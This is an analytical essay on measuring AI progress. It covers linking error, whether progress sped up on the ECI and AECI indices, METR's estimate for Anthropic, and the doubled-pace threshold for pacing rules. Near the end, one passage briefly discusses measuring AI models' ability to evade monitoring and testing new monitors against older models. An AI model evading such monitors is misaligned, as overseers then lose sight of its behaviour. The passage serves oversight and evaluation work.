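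### Why is acceleration harder to establish than growth?

Suppose 16 AI models come out at even intervals over two years, and each has an independent error of 2 points in its score. A straight line fitted to all 16 scores estimates the growth rate with a standard error of 0.8 points a year. If growth is 15 points a year, it is easy to distinguish from zero.

To look for acceleration, an analyst can fit one line to the first eight AI models and another to the last eight. The difference between the two growth rates has a standard error of 3.3 points a year, four times that of the growth rate from a single line through all the models. This is because each line covers half the time with half the data, and the difference combines the errors of both. Even a rise from 12 to 18 points a year, a speed-up of 50%, would fall just short of statistical significance.

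That calculation assumes the analyst chose the dividing date in advance. In practice, people usually look for a break because the chart seems to bend, then put the break where the bend is clearest. If an analyst tested ten unrelated dates on a straight trend, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Neighbouring dates give similar results, so testing thousands of them raises that chance less than thousands of unrelated tests would, but the usual significance tests still produce too many false alarms.

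Large changes are easier to find. Ho and colleagues say that their stitched index can detect rapid accelerations, such as those that might follow if AI began to automate AI research. This is plausible under good conditions. Suppose growth doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, eight AI models come out each year, and the analyst knows the old trend and the date of the change exactly. With errors of 2 points per model, the change would become statistically significant after about three months. A rise from 15 to 18 points a year would take almost a year to reach significance. Real analysts have to estimate the old trend and the date, so they need longer.

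### Epoch's break in April 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI tested for a break in the ECI. It took 149 AI models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record when they came out. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates, leaving out the earliest and latest tenth of the period. For each date, it fitted two straight lines that met there, then chose the date with the smallest squared errors.

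The best date for the speed-up was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85. The 90% bootstrap intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date.

Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using measures that penalise extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion, on which lower is better, was 43.6 for two lines and 48.8 for one, and two lines also scored better on a stricter criterion. When Epoch redrew the records, two lines scored better 90% of the time on the first criterion and about 80% on the stricter one. However, both criteria count the break date as one ordinary parameter, and searching over 5,000 dates gives more freedom to fit noise than one ordinary parameter does.

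The earlier growth rate also has little data behind it. Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those came within 14 weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022. Epoch's published scores for some of the record-holders show how uneven the early period was:

| From | To | Scores | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG, January 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 110.0 to 125.8 | 14 |
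| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 125.8 to 126.6 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 126.6 to 154.0 | 16 |

On these figures, progress might have been nearly as fast in 2022 as in 2025, with a pause after GPT-4. But the first row's growth rate would be 7 points a year instead of 14 if it started from GPT-3.5, which came out seven weeks after Megatron-Turing NLG and scored 118.6. GPT-4's score is also very uncertain, with an interval of 114.6 to 132.7. Epoch warns against relying on single scores from before 2023, though it reports that leaving those years out doesn't change its conclusions substantially.

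The bootstrap varied the AI models but not the benchmarks behind their scores, so its interval leaves out much of the linking error. That error is probably largest in the early years, because few benchmarks connect early models to later ones.

Epoch suggests that the break roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. The first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the best break date and three weeks after the end of its interval. Another Epoch AI analysis compares reasoning models with other models instead of searching for a break date. It found that the record for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. The ratio of 2.3 is not quite a measure of how much overall progress sped up, because developers could have shifted their best work to reasoning models and left the others to improve more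 slowly.

*Have AI capabilities accelerated?* provides the best evidence that the break is not just an artefact of the ECI. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. A curve that bends to follow noise should do badly on this test. Three measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines predicted best across the three.

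The shape of the trend matters for forecasts because two straight lines mean that progress changed pace once and then held steady, whereas a smooth upward curve would mean that it is still speeding up. The April 2024 analysis didn't test its two lines against smooth exponential growth.

### How Anthropic compares growth rates on AECI

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities and risks. In 2026 it used these documents to check whether progress on AECI, its internal index, had sped up. It fit a line to the scores of earlier models and checked whether newer ones lay above it, or fit a second line to the newer ones and divided its slope by the first line's.

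One such trend, fitted to eight AI models, rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about one point above it, which is less than four weeks of progress at that rate. If each score has an error of 2 points, a line through eight evenly spaced models would typically miss the next one by about 2.5 points even if the rate of progress had not changed. Opus 4.7's score alone is therefore no evidence of acceleration and little evidence against it.

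Claude Mythos Preview was further from the trend, gaining 8 points over Claude Opus 4.6 in two months. But one large jump can look like a lasting change of pace. The earlier trend of 15.7 points a year would account for 2.6 of the 8 points, leaving 5.4. If a jump of that size came in the middle of a year of otherwise steady growth, a line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would rise by about 23.8 points. Progress would seem 1.5 times as fast, although the underlying pace had not changed.

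We need AI models from after a jump to distinguish it from a change of pace. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace, but Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out because their capabilities continue to rise quickly. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models.

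A jump could still explain part of the increase. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's AECI chart with different trend lines. When the trend included both a jump at Mythos and a change in slope, growth after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier rate. When the second line started ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to benefit from Mythos, the ratio was 1.69. These are informal fits to a published chart, but they show that including a jump, a reasonable alternative to a change in slope alone, lowers the estimated speed-up without removing it.

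The unreleased AI models may also add less evidence than the same number of independent models would. Two of them have the same dates as public models, so dprkay suspects they are other versions of those models. If so, a fit that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures from the resulting assessment:

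| AECI growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With AI models from all developers | 1.4 |

The earlier period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's later progress was 1.9 times as fast, so one year of it amounts to almost two years of progress at the earlier rate.

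The low end of the range, 1.1, is well below the confidence interval. So an analyst who made different choices could find almost no acceleration, even though sampling variation in the main analysis makes a figure below 1.5 unlikely. METR's overall judgement is a speed-up of around 2 on well-specified tasks, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, which is rightly less precise than the confidence interval.

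The evidence that Anthropic redacted could justify more confidence than AECI alone does. But METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so we can't assume it settles whether progress has sped up.

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Errors near October 2025 would matter most, because the two trends meet there. A rough calculation can start from growth of 15.3 points a year up to October 2025 and 29 points in the year after. If the October 2025 score was 2 points too low, correcting it would raise the first rate to 16.5 and lower the second to 27, reducing the ratio from 1.9 to 1.6. A 4-point correction would reduce it to 1.4, the figure for all developers.

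The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its AI models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Benchmark scores would then overstate its competitors' capabilities, and including those scores could misrepresent real progress. The public evidence can't show which explanation is right. The first would mean that Anthropic's acceleration was smaller than it looks, while the second would be a reason to trust the figure of 1.9 more than 1.4.

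Another, simpler possibility is that the companies sped up at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break in the industry's trend came from OpenAI. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled around the introduction of reasoning models, when its models held most of the records. Anthropic's pace showed no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. The change is visible even on the public ECI.

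This would make the lower figure for all developers unsurprising. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so OpenAI was already improving at its faster pace for most of it. Suppose one company speeds up from 8 to 16 points a year in 2024, and a second speeds up from 9 to 18 in late 2025. The second company's pace has doubled, but when it takes the lead, the industry's record goes from rising 16 points a year to 18, an increase of only an eighth.

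On this account, the causes are also less clear. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to coding agents, which were still weak. nostalgebraist asks why the shift to large-scale training for reasoning couldn't also explain Anthropic's speed-up a year later. METR thinks non-AI factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but that most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, comes from AI. Its reasons for this view are redacted.

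### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must take extra precautions, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold as two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and it must be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

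METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 contains 2, so we can't tell from AECI whether the first condition holds. If we treat the interval as a probability distribution, allowing for its longer upper side, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is roughly 40%. With METR's broader range of 1.3 to 3, that chance would be about 50%.

How to act on this depends on the standard of proof. If the best estimate has to reach 2, 1.9 falls just short. If Anthropic has to rule out a doubling to stay below the threshold, it can't. If someone has to show beyond reasonable doubt that progress has doubled, the evidence is much too weak. With an interval of the same proportions, any estimate between about 1.4 and 2.5 would be inconclusive, because the lower limit would be below 2 and the upper limit above it.

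Waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of an early warning. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", also suggests a lower standard than proof. A best estimate near 2 with a long upper tail seems enough to justify the precautions, even though it doesn't establish that the pace of progress doubled.

Differences in the second decimal place have nevertheless played a part in the argument. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 for one of the indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, whereas the interval for the AECI estimate runs from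 21% below it to 47% above it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July AI models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

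The choice of baseline could decide the question by itself. According to dprkay, METR's line since October 2025 rises by about 29 points a year. That is 2.1 times one AECI trend from before the speed-up (13.6 points a year) and 1.8 times another (15.7). The comparison is rough because refitting an index can change its scores. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which supports using the higher baseline, but picking the fastest of several noisy periods tends to overstate the old pace.

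The second condition is also open to interpretation. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. A strict reading might require AI to account for the whole doubling, while a looser one would require only that AI be the main cause.

Errors in the ratio also grow when people use it to estimate how much AI helps researchers. Cotra argues that progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their own work must have sped up by even more, roughly the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress.

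If algorithms normally provide half of all progress and growth in computing power hasn't changed, a total speed-up of 1.9 times requires algorithmic progress to be 2.8 times as fast and researchers to be about 8 times as productive. At the ends of METR's interval, researchers would have to be 4 or 21 times as productive. Cotra estimates around 10 times, partly because new ideas get harder to find, and calls her estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, which is consistent with her estimate but also with much of the range.

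### What if the scale is stretched?

An error in linking can make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose an index rises by 10 points in one year, 10 in the next and 20 in the third. If a linking error has stretched the top of the scale to twice its proper length, the third year's rise was really 10 points as well.

A stitched index could make this mistake if it underestimated the slopes of its newest benchmarks. When an AI model's score rises from 27% to 73%, the index counts a gain of 20 points if the benchmark's slope is 0.1, but only 10 if it is 0.2. The risk is greatest for these benchmarks because they have few good scores, though more data would reduce it.

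More data would not answer the deeper objection that capability may have no scale with equal units. An IQ score, for example, describes a person's position relative to other people. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 cover the same number of standard deviations, but they are not necessarily equal amounts of intelligence. The points on a capability index likewise depend on the equation used to calculate them.

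The Rasch formula shows how much freedom this leaves. Take AI models with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that each improves on the last by the same amount. Now replace every ability and difficulty with its exponential, calling the results A and D. The formula becomes:

P(correct) = A / (A + D)

The rescaled model predicts exactly the same scores as before, but the abilities are now 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so progress accelerates sharply. No benchmark result could show which scale is the true one. Time horizons have the same ambiguity, even though an hour is a real unit, because a steady doubling time is a straight line on a logarithmic scale and a steeply rising curve in hours.

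So the claim that progress has sped up is incomplete without a scale. Evidence can support or refute the claim that the ECI record rose faster after April 2024 than before. To conclude from this that AI capability grew faster, we also need a reason to think that equal steps on the ECI are equal in some way that matters.

### Can other evidence get around the scale?

One way to test for a stretched scale is to compare the dates and scores at which different developers' trends break. If the scale were stretched above a certain score, every developer's trend would bend upwards at that score, whatever the date. A real change of pace would come at a certain date, and could come at different scores for different developers.

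OpenAI's trend steepened in 2024, when its best AI models went from about 128 to 136 on the ECI. Anthropic's models passed through the same scores with no visible change in slope, going from 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 146 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. A stretch in the scale at those scores therefore can't easily explain OpenAI's speed-up. nostalgebraist read these breaks from sparse, noisy data, so the test is only suggestive, but anyone with the scores could run it properly.

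For the period since October 2025, an analyst can compare Anthropic with the rest of the industry, much as PISA can compare two countries when the link between years is uncertain. Even if stretching explained the entire 1.4-fold speed-up for all developers, Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up would still be almost 1.4 times as large, and stretching that affected everyone equally couldn't explain the difference. Errors specific to Anthropic could explain it, including the low early scores that METR mentions.

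It is also reassuring that the ECI and METR's time horizon both show a speed-up in 2024, because they rely on different tests and the same linking error seems unlikely to affect both. But Epoch AI found an increase of about 40% on time horizons, dating from October 2024, compared with 85% on the ECI.

This agreement doesn't refute the objection about equal units, because both measures put steady exponential growth in task length on roughly a straight line and so would hide or reveal acceleration in similar ways. The agreement does make a smooth distortion a less likely explanation, since smoothly stretching a straight trend would produce a curve, not two straight lines that meet at a bend. But with only 17 records, it is hard to tell a sharp bend from a gentle curve.

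Benchmarks may share other distortions. dprkay suggests that capability indices might be biased towards straight lines, because researchers design new benchmarks in response to what AI models can do and developers train models in response to the benchmarks. If so, the indices could partly conceal a real acceleration.

Measures taken outside benchmarks don't all agree. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with data on tasks inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not show whether progress had sped up, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. Although this record covers only four months at one company,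 it is a reason to doubt that a speed-up on well-specified tasks carries over fully to ordinary research work.

Revenue is measured in equal units, and its growth has sped up. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. If OpenAI started with 90% of the revenue and Anthropic with 10%, and they grew 3.5-fold and 10-fold every year, the total would grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth had sped up.

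## How should a long-run AI trend be reported?

A published trend should let readers judge the uncertainty of any comparison along it. Error bars on single AI models aren't enough, because they don't show weak links between periods or errors that AI models share. Publishers could report much of this missing information using data they already have, but reducing the linking error would require running old AI models on new tests.

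### What to publish with the trend

PISA gives a linking error for each pair of rounds, and an AI index could do the same for each pair of years or versions. A single figure for the whole trend would hide which links are weakest. Next to each error, the publisher should state how many benchmarks and AI models connect the two periods, counting only scores well away from 0% and 100%, and where those scores come from. In Zhu's data, developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that link old and new AI models, compared with 19% on the others, so the link depends unusually heavily on scores that companies chose to report.

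Publishers should also release all the bootstrap or posterior draws together, because separate intervals don't show which errors cancel when two scores are compared. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 an ECI of 162.5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, with an interval of 159.0 to 164.9. If the two errors are independent, the chance that Fable 5 is really ahead is about 61%. If their correlation is 0.9, it is about 82%. With a file that has one row per draw and one column per AI model, a reader could find this chance by counting the rows in which Fable 5 scores higher. The reader could also use the file to calculate the error of a growth rate, or of the ratio between two growth rates. Each row should come from a full refit with redrawn benchmarks, so that the draws include the linking error.

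A table of results from other reasonable analyses shows how much a trend depends on the publisher's choices. Zhu chose the main analysis of AI prices in advance and published it beside five alternatives. Zhu departed from the plan once, ending the period in July 2026 because the August prices came from a different kind of source. A rule set earlier would have kept August, and including it increases the annual fall in log price from 0.51 to 0.73. Zhu reported both figures, so readers can judge the decision. Such a table should contain only analyses that a competent researcher might have chosen as the main one, or the range will be too wide to be informative.

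Finally, old scores should stay available when an index changes. In Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 speed-up, GPT-4 had an ECI of 125.8, with an interval of 114.6 to 132.7. A later table gives 126.2, with an interval of 120.8 to 130.1, about half as wide. Readers who have both versions can check whether the earlier intervals were wide enough. The versions share most of their data, so revised scores should fall inside the old 90% intervals well over 90% of the time. If many fall outside, the old intervals were too narrow.

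### Running old AI models on new tests

The best way to shrink linking error is to run older AI models on each new suite and keep some old tasks in it. Once old and new AI models have attempted the same new tasks, comparing them no longer requires a link between suites. The old AI models also can't have seen the new tasks in training, which didn't exist then. The old tasks provide a second comparison and already have human completion times.

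Keeping old tasks is less effective by itself. Suppose two suites are the same size, and the same tasks are unusually easy or hard for old and new AI models. Robitzsch's formula for overlapping tests, derived for PISA, implies that sharing half the tasks would reduce the error by only 29%. Halving the error would require sharing three quarters of them, which would leave little room for harder tasks.

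The linking error also depends on the number of task families. Suppose two suites share 30 tasks, three from each of ten families. Suppose also that the measured gain from an old AI model to a new one varies with a standard deviation of 1 doubling between families, and 1 doubling between tasks in the same family. The linking error is then √(1/10 + 1/30), or 0.37 doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that equals 1.3 months of progress.

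| Bridging tasks | Linking error (doublings) |
|---|---|
| 30 tasks: 10 families of 3 | 0.37 |
| 300 tasks: 10 families of 30 | 0.32 |
| 120 tasks: 40 families of 3 | 0.18 |
| 60 tasks: 60 families of 1 | 0.18 |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks if the families stay the same size, but only twice as many if every task comes from a different family. Adding tasks to the existing families hardly reduces the error. If a stitched index has four independent bridging benchmarks, halving its error would take sixteen such benchmarks.

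### Obstacles to rerunning old AI models

Testers should run old AI models on new tasks before developers withdraw the models. A developer that keeps a model's weights can still rerun it after withdrawing it. Models with downloadable weights are the most dependable bridges between old and new tasks, because nobody can withdraw every copy. But Epoch AI notes some evidence that their developers tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, so they shouldn't be the only bridges. METR also has to find a company that can run such a model reliably without retaining METR's private tasks.

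The software around an AI model, called a scaffold, also changes. METR chooses a scaffold for each AI model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. Suppose an old AI model had a time horizon of 1 hour with its original scaffold, and a new one has 6 hours with a better scaffold. If the old AI model reaches 1.5 hours with the better scaffold, 0.6 of the 2.6 doublings came from the scaffold. Those 0.6 doublings count if the trend describes the best available systems, but not if it describes AI models alone, so testers should run the bridging AI models with both scaffolds.

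Retesting old AI models takes less work than it seems. METR gives an AI model six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in total, and an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Giving six old models one attempt at each task would take no more attempts than evaluating one new model in full. It would also provide much more information about the link, because repeated attempts at the same task mostly give the same result. Writing new tasks and timing people on them is more expensive, which is another reason to keep the old tasks.

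Leaked tasks make newer AI models look better on old tests, and this can be hard to detect afterwards. Seven of the ten linking benchmarks in Zhu's study came out before nearly all the models in the data, so Zhu couldn't compare models released before and after those benchmarks. Testers can keep the bridging tasks private and write fresh tasks of the same kind. If new models do much better on the old tasks than on the fresh ones, while old models do equally well on both, leakage is a likely cause.

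Old AI models may also score too close to zero on new tasks for the results to be useful. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model released a year before the current leader has about a tenth of its horizon. With a success curve of slope 1, the leader would succeed on 50% of tasks whose length equals its horizon, and the older model would succeed on 9% of them. Rerunning old models on the hardest tasks can therefore link only about a year of progress. Longer links need a chain of reruns or a suite that includes easier tasks.

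MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has the problem at both ends of its scale. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%. If we rescale the scores so that guessing counts as 0%, GPT-2's score becomes only 10%, while GPT-3's 43.9% becomes 25%, which makes it a much better link. At the top of the scale, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers every valid question correctly would score only around 93% without matching faulty answers.

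### What do professional testing standards require?

Three American professional bodies for education research, psychology and educational measurement jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition has several requirements for linked scores:

- Publishers should explain how they linked alternate forms of a test and how accurate the link is. The commentary recommends reporting its standard error where possible.
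- If a link uses anchor items, publishers should describe those items and show how well they represent the tests.
- If the tests are too different for strict equating, publishers should give direct evidence that the scores are comparable, state which test-takers this applies to, and describe the link's limitations.
- If a test's specifications change, publishers should say so and warn that converted scores may not be strictly equivalent. After a substantial change, they should start a new scale or state clearly that the scores aren't directly comparable.

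These professional guidelines don't bind AI companies, but they suit AI indices well, particularly the requirement to name the test-takers. For example, a link based on general-purpose language models may not hold for a specialised coding system. The rule on changed specifications would also apply whenever METR introduces a new suite or Epoch AI changes its mix of benchmarks.

### What do AI publishers provide now?

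None of the four main publishers follows the whole list, but METR comes closest on time horizons.

| Practice | Epoch AI: ECI | METR: time horizons | Anthropic: AECI | Artificial Analysis: Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking error for each pair of periods or versions | Interval for each AI model instead | Results on both TH1 and TH1.1, from which readers can estimate it | Interval for the change in growth rate, calculated by METR | Interval based on repeated runs |
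| Draws released together | Public code for refitting the index | Public code and raw data for repeating the bootstrap | Little to work with, because most benchmarks are internal | Scores on each evaluation |
| Other reasonable analyses | Several trend curves | Many success curves and other checks | Range of growth ratios, from METR | Readers can reweight the evaluations |
| Old scores kept | In earlier analyses, while the current index changes | TH1 results and a dated list of corrections | In dated system cards | Numbered versions |

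Epoch AI's public code lets outsiders produce their own draws, though few readers will. Epoch AI also acknowledges that several curves fit each measure well, and concludes that it "cannot pin down a precise growth rate".

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) comes close to providing the table of alternatives that every publisher should include. METR also names some recent AI models it hasn't measured, which at one point included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Naming them is useful because leaving out a leading model can make a trend look flatter than it is.

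Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the models in each version of its index on the same evaluations, so only comparisons across versions need a link. In 2025 it estimated from repeated runs that the index's 95% interval was less than ±1%, but that interval covers only sampling error. Old measurements are also worth keeping. To study prices, Zhu had to recover the company's past figures from archived copies of its website. Zhu also had only one measurement of the number of tokens (pieces of text) that AI models use per task, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month.

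### Anthropic's proposal for pacing

Kaplan's December 2026 post replied to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Loss is especially useful for long trends because a company can test all its AI models on the same text. OpenAI tested 13 AI models on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity, a common way to express loss, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Measuring this sevenfold speed-up did not require linking different tests.

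Comparisons between companies do need a link. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of the post. Even the slopes may not be fully comparable, because one company's code may be more repetitive and leave less room for improvement. An independent organisation could solve this by testing every company's models on the same private texts. If it used several texts, it could also estimate how much the comparison depends on the choice of text.

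Kaplan's main objection to limits based on loss is that they miss progress from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that uses rewards. The accounts of the post give these figures:

| AI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. The AECI scores have no intervals, but even if each had an independent standard error of 2 points, the 12-point gap between the two models would be more than four times its standard error. An interval would matter more for the 3-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

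Kaplan also warns that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening their AI models, and that a limit on pretraining could push them towards riskier reinforcement learning. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the first problem with an extremely capable AI model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. No bootstrap would detect this, because the error comes from the measure itself.

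According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan proposes tracking not only loss but also the overall capability of finished AI models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures guards against the faults of any one, but each still needs its own error estimate. The monitoring measure also needs bridges between monitors. If AI models evade a new monitor more often than their predecessors evaded the old one, the new monitor may be worse. Running the older models against the new monitor would show whether it is.

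Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check these figures. The evaluators could also check unreleased AI models, which matter for any limit on capability. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2.

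### What if the interval spans the threshold?

A rule that requires a company to act when a growth rate crosses a threshold should state in advance how likely the crossing has to be. Otherwise people will argue about the standard of proof once the estimate is known, as they have over Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace.

A false alarm imposes costly precautions for no reason, while a missed alarm leaves a company without precautions it needs. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when:

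probability of a crossing > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed alarm)

If a missed alarm does nine times as much harm as a false one, the company should act once the probability exceeds 10%. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies a probability of roughly 40%, so precautions are worthwhile if a missed alarm does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false one. That seems very likely when the danger is AI research speeding up beyond human control and the precaution is temporary.

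The table compares three standards for the same threshold of 2, assuming that every estimate has an interval with the same proportions as METR's.

| Probability of a crossing needed to act | Estimate that triggers action | Chance of an alarm if the true ratio is 1.5 | If it is 2 | If it is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.63 | 30% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 4% | 50% | 92% |
| 97.5% | 2.73 | under 0.1% | 2.5% | 29% |

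Requiring near-certainty prevents nearly all false alarms but would miss a true speed-up of 2.5 times in 71% of cases. The 10% standard catches most real crossings but has a 30% chance of a false alarm when progress is 1.5 times as fast. Such an alarm still has some value, because the danger doesn't begin exactly at 2. The estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic would both meet the 10% standard but not the others.

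The choice of standard also affects companies' incentives. If the interval were twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, the 10% standard would trigger at 1.33 and the 97.5% standard only at 3.7. A company therefore has a reason to measure its progress more precisely under the 10% standard, but benefits from measuring it badly under the 97.5% standard.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) make a similar choice in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather restrict some harmless uses of computing power than exempt uses that speed up AI progress. The main argument against a low standard is that repeated false alarms are expensive and could lead companies to weaken or abandon the rule. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. With a true ratio of 1.5, four independent checks would have a 76% chance of triggering the 10% standard at least once.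 The real figure would be lower because successive estimates share much of their data.

A graded rule would reduce this drawback. A 10% chance of a crossing could trigger small steps, such as an outside review and more reruns of old AI models, while slowing development could require a higher probability. The company could lift the precautions if better measurements lowered the probability.

Waiting for more data also has a drawback, because AI keeps improving in the meantime. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their index reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months. By then, a company moving at the doubled pace would have made as much progress as it previously made in four to six months.

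The rule also has to specify a scale, a version of the index and a baseline period. OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026, which would exceed a threshold of 2. On AECI, METR's estimate for all developers together is only 1.4. If the rule doesn't specify the measure, a company can choose one that keeps it below the threshold.
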